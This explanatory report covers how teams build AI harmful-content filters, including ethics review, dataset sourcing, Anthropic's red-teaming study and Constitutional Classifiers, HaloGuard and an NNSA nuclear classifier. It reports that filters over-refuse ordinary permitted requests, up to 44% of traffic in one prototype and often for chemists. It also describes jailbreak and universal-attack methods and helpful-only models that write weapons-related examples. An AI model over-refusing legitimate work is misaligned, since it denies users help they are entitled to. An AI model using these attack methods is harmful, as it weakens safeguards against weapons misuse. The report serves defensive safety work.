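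Registration doesn't mean that anyone has judged whether the project needs the material. The University of Essex's *Registration process of security sensitive research materials* says the register is meant to show the authorities that the university knows about the research, and is expressly not a way of reviewing it. Registration also doesn't make it safe to share the material. The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for the storage and handling of security-sensitive research material* warn that anyone who distributes material encouraging terrorism risks prosecution, even if it is already public elsewhere.

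### What conferences check

Conference review covers papers from companies as well as universities, so it can catch projects that no ethics board has seen. Most big language-processing conferences use ACL Rolling Review, the Association for Computational Linguistics' shared reviewing service. Authors fill in a checklist that asks whether they discussed potential risks, what they told and paid their annotators, and whether an ethics board approved the data collection. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that conferences would start publishing these answers with accepted papers. A misleading answer can lead to rejection without full review.

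If a reviewer flags an ethical problem, the ethics committee examines the paper. The committee can recommend accepting the paper, rejecting it on ethical grounds, or accepting it on condition that the authors fix particular problems (Bender, 2024). If acceptance is conditional, the committee checks the final version.

Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, reviewers must base their objections on the ACL's code of ethics and should not rely on national laws, since authors may live in another country. Reviewers therefore shouldn't be expected to notice that a British author's dataset is illegal to possess in Britain. The guidelines list dual use as a possible problem, but the ACL ethics committee limits its chairs to considering how authors did the research and excludes "future uses beyond what authors discuss". The exclusion resembles the gap in the Common Rule and gives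 authors a reason not to mention misuse.

NeurIPS (2026) also sends flagged papers to separate ethics reviewers. It does not publicly label those papers, and if one is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. The reviewers consider whether the concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough about it, but NeurIPS does not expect them to remove the risk completely.

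USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, has been less consistent. It first required an ethics section for 2025, and turned away more than a fifth of the first batch of submissions, mostly because they lacked one. For 2026 it required authors to analyse who might be affected by their work and how. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) was written to help them do this. For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) recommends an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds.

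The 2027 USENIX rules also let authors withhold data, such as an attack corpus, from the public if attackers could use it. But USENIX wants them to give it to the reviewers if at all possible, through an anonymous link that does not track who opens it. Reviewers must keep the data confidential, which is a poor safeguard for working weapons instructions because the authors would not know who had received a copy. They should explain in the paper why they are withholding the data.

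### Review inside companies

AI companies publish a good deal about what their red-teamers found but very little about who approved the testing. Their safety frameworks mostly deal with models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, an internal group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether to release it. An outsider can't learn from this whether anyone reviews plans such as having a contractor spend a month writing messages that encourage suicide.

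The Common Rule doesn't generally apply to a company's privately funded research. Some companies, such as Microsoft, have set up ethics boards anyway, and others can hire a commercial one. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that a company has far more money and legal help than the people it studies. It may also ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, and people may be afraid to report harm even when the agreement allows it.

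Companies also review papers before publication, and safety is only one of the reasons. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before writing about sensitive topics, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. A company might hold back an attack corpus because it is dangerous or because it shows how badly its product performs, and outsiders can't tell which unless the reviewers record their reasons.

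### Is review slow and box-ticking?

Many researchers see ethics review as bureaucratic box-ticking that delays harmless work. The complaint about box-ticking is harder to answer than the one about delay. The length of the delay depends partly on which review they need, since a board can usually confirm an exemption faster than it can complete a full review.

In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025 and found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations in the main track were blank or no more than ten words long. Length is a crude measure, as Jinnath and Zhao admit, and some papers do carry little risk. Contradictions, such as denying any use of annotators and then answering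 "yes" to a question about them, are harder to excuse, and they appeared in 15.5% of main-track checklists.

Even when reviewers raise a concern, authors rarely change the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found later versions of 446 papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another large AI conference, and that had been rejected or withdrawn. In 217 the authors had made no visible change in response to the flag, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about the problem. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for instance by removing identifying details or adding a safety test. Some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

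Some of the flags were probably mistaken. In the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues studied closely, usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, and in six the authors already followed the relevant practice. Nishi and colleagues also couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Still, 17% is low for a process meant to make research safer, and timing seems to be much of the reason. Once a team has paid its annotators and trained its filter, rewriting the limitations section is far easier than collecting the data again.

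Nishi and colleagues propose that authors make an ethics submission before the full paper and confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Both measures would need more reviewers, and the ACL ethics committee says it already has too few. USENIX instead expects little ethical analysis of routine methods and reserves the effort for work with new or serious risks. This is sensible if someone can reliably tell which work is risky, but authors have an interest in calling their own work routine.

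### Reviewing the 30,000 messages

The partners' project could go through all of these reviews without anyone examining its most dangerous part.

| Reviewer | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Distress, consent and pay among annotators the university recruits | Misuse of the weapons messages; annotators the company hires |
| Funding panel like Stanford's | Misuse; groups whose ordinary speech the filter might block | The whole project, if the company pays for it |
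| Dual-use biology committee | Laboratory work, which the project doesn't do | Every message, including those about pathogens |
| British university register | Extremist or weapons documents that could lead to an arrest | Whether the project needs them; the company's copies |
| Conference ethics reviewers | Missing consent or approval; a risky plan to release data | Harm already done; risks the authors leave out |
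| Company review | Legal liability; damage to the company's reputation | Harm to contractors; the public value of unflattering results |

The self-harm messages would get the most attention, at least if the university recruits the annotators, because ethics boards know how to ask about distress. The 3,500 harmful weapons messages would get the least because they are unlikely to upset anyone, the biology rules do not cover them, and dozens of people may have had copies by the time a conference reviewer reads about them.

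The partners should arrange a review of the weapons messages themselves before anyone writes or collects any. The reviewer should know the relevant weapons field, have no stake in the product, and have written authority from both partners to stop that part of the work. The partners should also send the ethics board one application covering everyone who will read or write messages, whichever partner pays them. If the board replies that the company's annotators are outside its remit, the partners will need to find another reviewer for them.

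## Collecting real messages and paying people to write them

Once reviewers have approved the plan, the partners should check how many of the messages they need are already in existing datasets before adding more, because somebody has to read nearly every harmful message they add.

### What existing datasets cover

Hate speech is easy to find. By 2020, researchers had published at least 63 datasets of abusive language, 27 of them from Twitter, according to *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). But when OpenAI built its moderation filter, it had so much trouble finding public data on self-harm that it began with examples generated by a model, as *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* describes (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

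A large dataset on the right topic can still produce a poor filter if its text differs from the messages the filter will check. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 queries that people had typed into a demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on queries from this collection. The model scored 42.7 out of 100 when trained on six older datasets combined, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed toxic messages and false alarms. It scored 72.1 when trained on about 5,000 of the chatbot queries. People on social media mostly post opinions, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so harmful messages look different in the two places.

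OpenAI had the same problem with a filter trained on roughly 90,000 public examples. It scored 0.063 for self-harm on messages from OpenAI's own users, where 1 is perfect. After the team added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled messages from users, the score rose to 0.621, and nearly all of the gain came with the users' messages. The test favours those messages because it drew on the same traffic, but that is also the traffic the filter has to handle.

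The partners can check this with a small test. They label a few hundred messages of the kind their filter will receive, train a trial filter on public data, and see which of the labelled messages it gets wrong. Then they only need to collect more messages of the kinds it got wrong.

### Active learning

Active learning reduces the number of messages people have to read by having them label only those the filter classifies with the least confidence. A team trains a rough filter on a small labelled set and uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled messages from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). People label the messages with scores closest to 0.5. The team retrains the filter with the new labels and repeats the process.

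In each round, Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of user messages, masked personal details and scored the messages with their latest filter. They then gave annotators some messages picked at random, some that the filter scored as probably harmful, and some that it could not classify with confidence. Without the random messages, a team would rarely discover harmful messages that the filter confidently lets through.

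To test the method, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 user messages and chose about 2,000 to label. They compared the results with choosing messages at random. About 40% of the actively chosen messages were harmful (mostly sexual content), against 3.4% of the random ones, and active selection improved the filter more in every category. It also raised the share of self-harm messages from 0.09% to 1.85%, but that is still only 37 messages in 2,000. At that rate the partners would have to label about 190,000 messages to get 3,500 on self-harm, so they can't rely on this method alone for their rarest topics.

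Active learning also lets a team stop labelling sooner. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated it on tweets and Wikipedia comments that already had labels. In one pool of 20,000 Wikipedia comments, 5% of them abusive, the filter needed only 220 labels to reach 90% of the score it got from the whole pool. Labelling the whole pool would mean reading 1,000 abusive comments, while labelling 220 would mean reading only 110 even if half of them were abusive. The abuse in these datasets was mostly explicit, though, and a filter would probably need more examples of veiled abuse. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale also warn that the messages a filter has trouble classifying may be the most harmful ones to read.

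By 2026, cheap labels from language models had weakened the case for active learning. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, started with 277,902 German TikTok comments and used one model to pick out the 25,974 about immigration. They paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label these for hostility to immigrants, whereas human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416. They trained four small language models as filters, and three did better with GPT-5.2's labels than with 3,800 human ones. Active learning did not reliably beat choosing comments at random, perhaps because the first model had already picked out the relevant ones. Other teams still try to label less. Google Research (2025), for example, described a 10,000-fold reduction in training data with "high-fidelity labels".

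Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to check the results. Crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile. Filters trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong, so a moderation team that reviews only the uncertain cases would catch fewer mistakes. A sensible compromise is to let a model label most of the training data and have several people label each message in the test set. People like the workers in Kenya whom an OpenAI contractor paid to label abuse would then have much less of it to read.

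### What it takes to find 3,000 harmful messages

If 1% of the messages in a source are harmful, the partners would have to read 300,000 random messages on average to find 3,000 harmful ones (3,000 ÷ 0.01). In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues paid annotators for an hour to label 200 short comments. At that speed, 300,000 messages would take 1,500 hours with one reader per message.

A screening model can set aside messages that are probably harmless. Lin and colleagues used a cautious screen, which saved about 60% of the labelling and missed one of 48 toxic messages in a trial. The partners could use a stricter screen that keeps fewer messages. If 40% of the messages it kept were harmful, as in OpenAI's selection, and it kept 80% of all harmful messages, then to find 3,000 harmful messages the partners would have to collect 3,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 375,000 messages but read only 3,000 ÷ 0.4 =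 7,500.

| Screen | Messages collected | Messages people read | Reading time | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1,500 hours | 0 |
| Cautious | 306,000 | 123,000 | 610 hours | 64 |
| Strict | 375,000 | 7,500 | 38 hours | 750 |

The 750 missed messages are the ones a new filter needs most, because existing filters can't recognise them. They are also hard to find. Someone who read 2,000 of the 367,500 rejected messages at random would find about four.

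Screening saves a great deal of labour, but annotators read the same 3,000 harmful messages whichever screen the partners use, and those messages make up a larger share of what they read. With the strict screen, two in five messages they read are harmful, instead of one in a hundred.

A rate of 1% is also high compared with OpenAI's random samples, in which 0.17% of messages were hateful and 0.09% concerned self-harm. At 0.09%, the partners would need about 3.3 million messages to find 3,000.

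### Keyword searches and scraped posts

Because hate speech is rare, many teams have collected it by searching social media for slurs and other words common in hate speech. This is quick, but it mostly finds hate speech containing those words, and a filter trained on the results may learn to recognize little else. Searching this way can also introduce accidental patterns into the data. In 2019 Michael Wiegand and colleagues examined a well-known Twitter dataset and found that "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse, because many of its sexist posts were about women who present sport. OpenAI's filter learned to treat the "#" symbol as a sign of hate, probably because many of its hateful examples came from datasets of tweets.

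Selecting messages by source and topic works better than selecting them by insult. Hakimi and colleagues took comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and selected them by subject. They got hostile comments without slurs, as well as harmless arguments about immigration policy, which make good near-misses.

Scraped posts are realistic examples of what people write on social media, so they suit a filter for a forum better than one for a chatbot. They cover hate speech well but requests for weapons instructions poorly. The people who wrote the posts never agreed to take part, and usually don't know that a project has collected them.

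### Chatbot logs and consent

Records of chatbot use are closer to what most safety filters will see. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known public collection, *WildChat*, by offering free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for users' conversations. Users had to accept an agreement about how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, then click through a second message about publication. The researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

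Lin and colleagues relied on weaker consent for ToxicChat. Vicuna's website had a notice that the service collected conversations and reserved the right to distribute them, but users can easily miss such a notice. Lin and colleagues labelled the queries themselves instead of sending them to crowdworkers, because personal details might remain in the text.

Even explicit consent doesn't cover other people whom a user writes about, such as a former partner or a suicidal friend. Someone in distress may also click "OK" without thinking about publication. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove details such as names and phone numbers, and they scrambled users' internet addresses before publishing them with a rough location. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, cites later research that found sensitive information still in the data. Researchers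 can also link conversations from the same person. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of story writing, did this even for users who seemed to have switched addresses.

WildChat is less useful to the partners than its size suggests. Two automatic tools between them flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, but 88.5% of the messages flagged by OpenAI's tool were sexual. That tool flagged only 0.14% of user messages as hate and 0.05% as self-harm, or roughly 3,700 and 1,300 messages in the whole collection, spread across 68 languages. Some of the rest is repetitive because users copied attack prompts from the internet. One prompt appears 3,903 times, from only 211 users. The partners would have to remove these copies before dividing the data into training and test sets.

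Users who want free, anonymous access are also unusual. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which studied personal disclosures in WildChat, suggests that this kind of access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. That helps a team looking for harmful messages, but it makes WildChat a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere. A company with its own chatbot has better data in its logs, if its terms told users about this use.

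### Privacy law and deletion requests

In the European Union and Britain, a message is personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a living person. Data protection law therefore often still applies after a project replaces names with codes, and it can cover public posts too. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a separate British version, a project needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or, for a university, a task in the public interest. It needs a further justification for information about health, religion, sexuality or political opinions. Many self-harm messages reveal something about the writer's health, and many hateful posts reveal political opinions. Research can provide that justification if the project has proper safeguards, such as keeping only the personal details it needs.

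The United States has no general federal privacy law, and some state laws exempt publicly available information. An American partner might therefore scrape a forum without any formal assessment, then create a legal problem for its British partner by sending it the file.

People can ask a project to erase their data, and anyone who gave consent can withdraw it. European law lets researchers refuse erasure if it would seriously impair the research, but the partners would struggle to argue that about a single message out of 30,000. They should be able to find the message and every copy of it, so each needs an identifier that links it to its source. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, but the partners would still have to consider whether their filter could reproduce the message.

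Publication makes deletion much harder. WildChat's creators remove material when users ask, but they can't delete copies that others have downloaded. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* offers a partial solution called rehydration. Its released data is incomplete, and users have to fill in the conversations from the official WildChat files. If a conversation has been removed from those files, new users can't restore it.

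### Paying people to write hate speech

A project can avoid most of these privacy problems by paying people to invent messages. Vidgen and colleagues did this for hate speech in late 2020 and early 2021. They hired 20 annotators at £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and paid for training and daily meetings. The annotators typed messages into a website to try to make a filter misclassify them. After each of the four rounds, the researchers retrained the filter on the new messages, so the annotators had to find new weaknesses.

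| Round | What the annotators did | Messages | Share that fooled the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented messages freely | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of known weaknesses; edited messages to reverse the label | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Took inspiration from real hateful posts; edited messages as before | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | Each studied hatred of one assigned group; edited messages as before | 10,152 | 27.7% |

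The first-round filter was trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries, and the annotators still fooled it more than half the time. This is more evidence that a large dataset isn't necessarily a good one.

In the second round, half of the messages were small edits that turned hate into something harmless or the reverse, for example by changing the target from "black people" to "the local council". Such edits are an efficient way to make near-misses. But some annotators reused one sentence with different groups in it, which the filter soon learned to spot, and others wrote things that nobody would really post. The researchers banned templates and asked for more realism. The filter also did much worse on messages by annotators whose work it hadn't trained on, so it had partly learned the habits of individual writers. From then on, the researchers tested it partly on messages by new writers.

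The last two rounds were more realistic, and the annotators agreed less often about what counted as hate. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Real hatred is often ambiguous, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the work was careless.

On HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech filters, accuracy rose from 60% for the first filter to 95% for the last. The improvement is probably real but somewhat overstated, because the list of weaknesses in the second round resembles what HateCheck tests. The text also contains no strangers' posts, since annotators had to substantially change anything they found. Although the annotators invented messages, they still had to look for real hatred and read it in the last two rounds, and 55% of them had been targets of online abuse themselves.

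### Anthropic's red-teaming study

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack its language models, as Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The researchers recruited 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, while Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

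Anthropic told workers to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chance of catching a failure and gave Anthropic pairs of replies for training another model to score harmlessness. Afterwards the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The result was 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other types showed no such trend. Models that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful were the hardest to attack, though often because their replies were evasive.

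Anthropic suggested topics but required none, and told workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. This was considerate, but it left gaps in the data. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination, hate speech and violence were common, while self-harm and terrorism were much rarer. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Some workers asked for instructions for building a bomb, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The attacks were also less varied than you'd expect from their number, since about 50 people wrote 80% of them and some used templates to earn money faster.

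Ganguli and colleagues report that workers enjoyed the task, but their survey covered only the people who reviewed finished attacks, all of them Upwork freelancers. It collected 49 responses from 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". The survey was optional, and anyone who found the work distressing may have ignored it or already left. The reviewers also had good conditions, including hourly pay, a group chat with the researchers, and a preview that let them skip any conversation. For the hundreds of people who only wrote attacks, there is little more than informal feedback. The survey is modest evidence that some people can review such text comfortably with good support, but it doesn't show how writing attacks for months affects people.

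Anthropic published the attacks in August 2022 with no restrictions on access, having told workers that it might release their conversations without names. Ganguli and colleagues argued that other researchers could use the data to study failures and build filters, that a smaller collection of attacks had already been useful, and that few groups could afford to make their own. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and the whole project at least ten times as much. The risks were that people could use the data to train a harmful model or exploit weaknesses in deployed systems, that readers might find it upsetting, that some personal details might have escaped the filter, and that journalists might pick out the worst examples. The team consulted academics and people at three other companies, who generally favoured release, but the team felt that there should have been a neutral forum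 for discussing it.

The decision looks right for that dataset because most of the attacks came from people with no known expertise, and the models were far weaker than today's. Other developers, probably including *Reflex-Guard*'s, have benefited too. The same argument would not justify publishing a weapons specialist's successful attacks on a 2026 model.

Since then, models have taken over much of the routine writing, as they did for HaloGuard. Companies increasingly pay people for things that models do less well, such as judging whether an answer about biological weapons is correct, or pay only for attacks that succeed. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public prize competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. Prizes attract skilled attackers, but they encourage everyone to pursue the kinds of attack that win, so coverage can be as uneven as in Anthropic's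 study.

### Sources for the 30,000 messages

For hate speech, the partners can take most of their 3,500 harmful messages from public datasets, including the one by Vidgen and colleagues. They could then hire a small trained team to write veiled hatred and edit it into near-misses. The test set should include messages by writers whose work is not in the training data.

Messages that encourage self-harm are the hardest to source. Real examples are rare and private, and asking people to write thousands of them could harm the writers. The partners should save any they find in logs collected with proper consent for the test set, where realism matters most, and consider using a model to write the training examples.

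The filter's developers should pay two or three weapons specialists to write requests that leave out working details. A larger group would add little knowledge and be harder to supervise. The 5,100 ordinary messages can come from the logs of chatbot users who consented, after someone has checked them for personal details that the software missed.

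## Generating harmful examples with a model

A language model can write thousands of messages encouraging self-harm in a few hours. A team can also ask it for the specific kinds of examples that public datasets lack. The best-documented method comes from Anthropic, which needed examples of requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, along with answers to them. It could hardly scrape these from the web or ask crowdworkers to write them.

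### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that stop people from getting weapons information out of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers worried most about "universal" attacks, in which a single method gets a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a field. Someone without training would need reliable answers to many questions in a row, so an attack that works once or twice would help them much less.

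The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the filter should block and allow. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the harmful side lists topics such as acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly restricted chemicals. The harmless side is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap is made, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as planning a school shooting.

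This filter is meant to catch only chemical weapons, so its training data labels a school shooting "harmless". The label teaches the filter to recognise chemical weapons rather than anything that sounds menacing, and other safeguards have to catch the rest. Synthetic labels therefore mean little without the rules used to assign them. A team that reused this data in a general filter without reading those rules would train it to allow harmful text about school shootings.

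Next, a helpful-only model writes questions that cover all the rules. Anthropic trains this kind of model to follow instructions but doesn't train it to refuse harmful ones. An ordinary chatbot would refuse many of these requests. The helpful-only model then writes harmful and harmless replies to the questions. It still occasionally refuses or goes off topic. Another model checks for refusals and removes them, because a refusal labelled as a harmful reply would train the filter to treat refusals as harmful.

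The team then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known attack techniques, while keeping their meaning. For the first version, Sharma and colleagues also had the helpful-only model invent new attacks. They left these out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples from this step were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels unreliable.

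Finally, Anthropic trains one language model to check the user's message and another to check Claude's reply as Claude writes it. The second filter updates its score after each word or part of a word and can stop the reply midway. The training data also includes ordinary harmless messages from contractors, not from Anthropic's users. The filters worked best when they started from models that had not yet learned to refuse anything, because a model that already treats all talk of explosives as dangerous has trouble learning a narrower rule.

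The harmless rules helped the filters catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding examples written from them made the filters over 40% more robust. Developers usually set a filter's threshold so that it wrongly blocks only a small share of ordinary messages. If the filter can't distinguish soap-making from nerve agents, they have to set the threshold so high that attacks get through.

### The cost in wrongly refused requests

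Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal attack. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a chatbot almost unusable.

A later version, with many more harmless rules, blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It refused only about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and needed 23.7% more computation. But the people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never targeted this version, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that one filter could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users.

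The filter also refuses some users much more often than others, which the average doesn't show. The later version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a standard exam-style test, but 26% of those in a set of very difficult science questions. A working chemist might therefore be refused every day, even though a schoolchild would rarely notice the filter. Anthropic's 2026 biology filter caused the same problem for biologists until the company added exemptions.

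*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A check that uses very little compute monitors the main model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger filter, which evaluates each reply together with the question that prompted it. Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic for a month from December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no universal attack.

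The newer design's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% listed for the older design in Cunningham and colleagues' results table. That is a fairer comparison than the one they make with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by a factor of nearly eight. The larger gain is in computation, which fell to 3.5% of what the older design used.

This gain came mostly from changing how the system processes conversations, since Cunningham and colleagues still used the 2025 method for making training data. They trained the low-compute check on about a quarter of their examples and found that adding more did not help. In 2025, by contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that their filters improved substantially with more data. A team should therefore train on a small batch first and see whether adding examples still raises the score, because it has to guard every extra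 hazardous reply.

### HaloGuard's paired examples

Astroware adapted Anthropic's method for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a filter that anyone can download. Before generating any examples, the developers settled on 29 sets of rules about kinds of harm and 17 about everyday requests, and divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Setting the rules first is sensible, because a team that writes them after looking at the data may end up with rules that fit whatever was easy to collect.

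The 17 everyday sets cover topics such as cooking and gardening, like much of Anthropic's harmless list. The other 29 also contain harmless rules, which cover legitimate requests that come close to a particular harm. For each harmful subcategory, the developers listed the legitimate requests a filter would most easily confuse with it. A model then wrote each harmful request together with one of these near-misses, in the same tone. The near-miss approaches the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism. Each pair is kept together in either the training data or the test data, so the filter can't do well in the test by remembering a topic.

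HaloGuard beat the other open filters in its developers' tests. The larger version averaged 92.1 out of 100, and the best competitor averaged 87.0. Those filters differ from HaloGuard in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pairing contributed.

The developers had several models translate the examples into 46 languages, and the models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful ones. One check only recognised refusals in English, so it missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labelled as harmless. A model meant to verify translations rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones in Amharic, so the developers turned this check off for several African languages.

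The larger version of the finished filter wrongly flagged 61% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages and 53% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% in English on the same test. The developers attribute this to a lack of training data. Whatever the cause, a team that generates text in a language none of its members can read needs to pay someone who can read it.

The report on HaloGuard ends by inviting others to inspect the constitution and rerun the process. The download page, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, offers the filter under a permissive licence and includes a short policy and the names of the 29 harmful categories. It doesn't link to the training data or the full rules, although the report prints samples of the rules. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, which covers an earlier filter, describes that filter's training data as "proprietary".

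Withholding 440,000 harmful prompts is defensible, but it is harder to justify withholding the harmless rules, which are unlikely to help an attacker and would show outsiders what the filter treats as harmful. Outsiders can at least rerun the benchmarks with the released filter. That might settle a discrepancy Astroware itself points out, which is that the report gives the larger version's false-alarm rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

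### A nuclear filter without shared secrets

Much of the knowledge a company needs to write good rules about nuclear weapons is classified, so the company may not be allowed to see it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has that knowledge but can't share its secrets with a company. Anthropic and the NNSA still built a classifier together, although Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations.

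NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic generated more prompts like the examples NNSA gave it, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. NNSA could correct a label without explaining the classified reason for it, and no user's conversation left the company.

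In early tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since all of the errors were missed prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been worrying ones (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.97^80), so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks.

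The classifier raised some false alarms once it was running on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well, and that it caught test prompts from company red-teamers who didn't know it was running. But the company gave no error rate for real traffic.

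The partners in the 30,000-message project could divide the work the same way. Their weapons specialists would write the indicators and correct the labels, and the company's engineers would generate the prompts without having to learn what the specialists know.

### The generator as a hazard

A capable helpful-only model usually needs tighter control than the weapons messages it writes, because someone who steals the model can ask for information that isn't in the messages and for help with answers they don't understand. The messages have to be secured as well. The partners should let only one or two named people run the model, with a fixed list of prompts and a log of every request, and should close off access when the job is finished.

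Large AI companies already have models that don't refuse harmful requests. University groups mostly don't, but they can download open models that other people have modified to remove refusals. Keeping a copy adds little danger, since anyone else can download it too. These models also tend to be less capable, which helps here because their weapons advice is less likely to work. If the provider's terms allow it, researchers may also be able to generate some of the examples with a commercial chatbot.

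If the partners copy HaloGuard's proportions, 19,500 of their 30,000 messages will be harmless, and an ordinary model can write those instead of a helpful-only one. But a filter may then learn to distinguish the two models' writing styles rather than harmful and harmless messages, much as the filter that Vidgen and colleagues trained partly learned the habits of individual annotators. To avoid this, the partners could have the helpful-only model write some of the harmless messages too, or have one model rewrite everything in the same range of styles.

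Weapons advice from a model may be correct, and the engineers running the job usually can't tell. Having a specialist check it can make it more dangerous, because an untrained person can't do much with instructions that may be wrong in several places but can rely on them once the mistakes are marked. Specialists should therefore check whether each label is right without assessing the technical accuracy of the advice.

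Grading guides carry the same risk. Sharma and colleagues judged whether an attack had succeeded by having models list the key facts in a helpful-only model's answer, then counting how many appeared in Claude's reply. For a dangerous question, such a list would summarize what an attacker needs to know. The researchers chose test questions whose answers were not themselves hazardous, and other teams should do the same.

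### When a filter can learn without the working details

A project can avoid much of this danger if its filter doesn't require examples with working details. Whether it does depends on what the filter has to distinguish.

| The filter's job | Text it can learn from | Working details |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a topic, such as biology | Textbooks and ordinary questions | Not needed |
| Recognise a harmful request | Requests that show what the user wants | Rarely needed |
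| Tell usable instructions from general discussion | Replies of both kinds | Probably needed, at least for testing |

As a first step, OpenAI has used a filter that only checks whether a conversation is about biology. A more careful system then examines the conversations that are. HaloGuard was trained only on requests.

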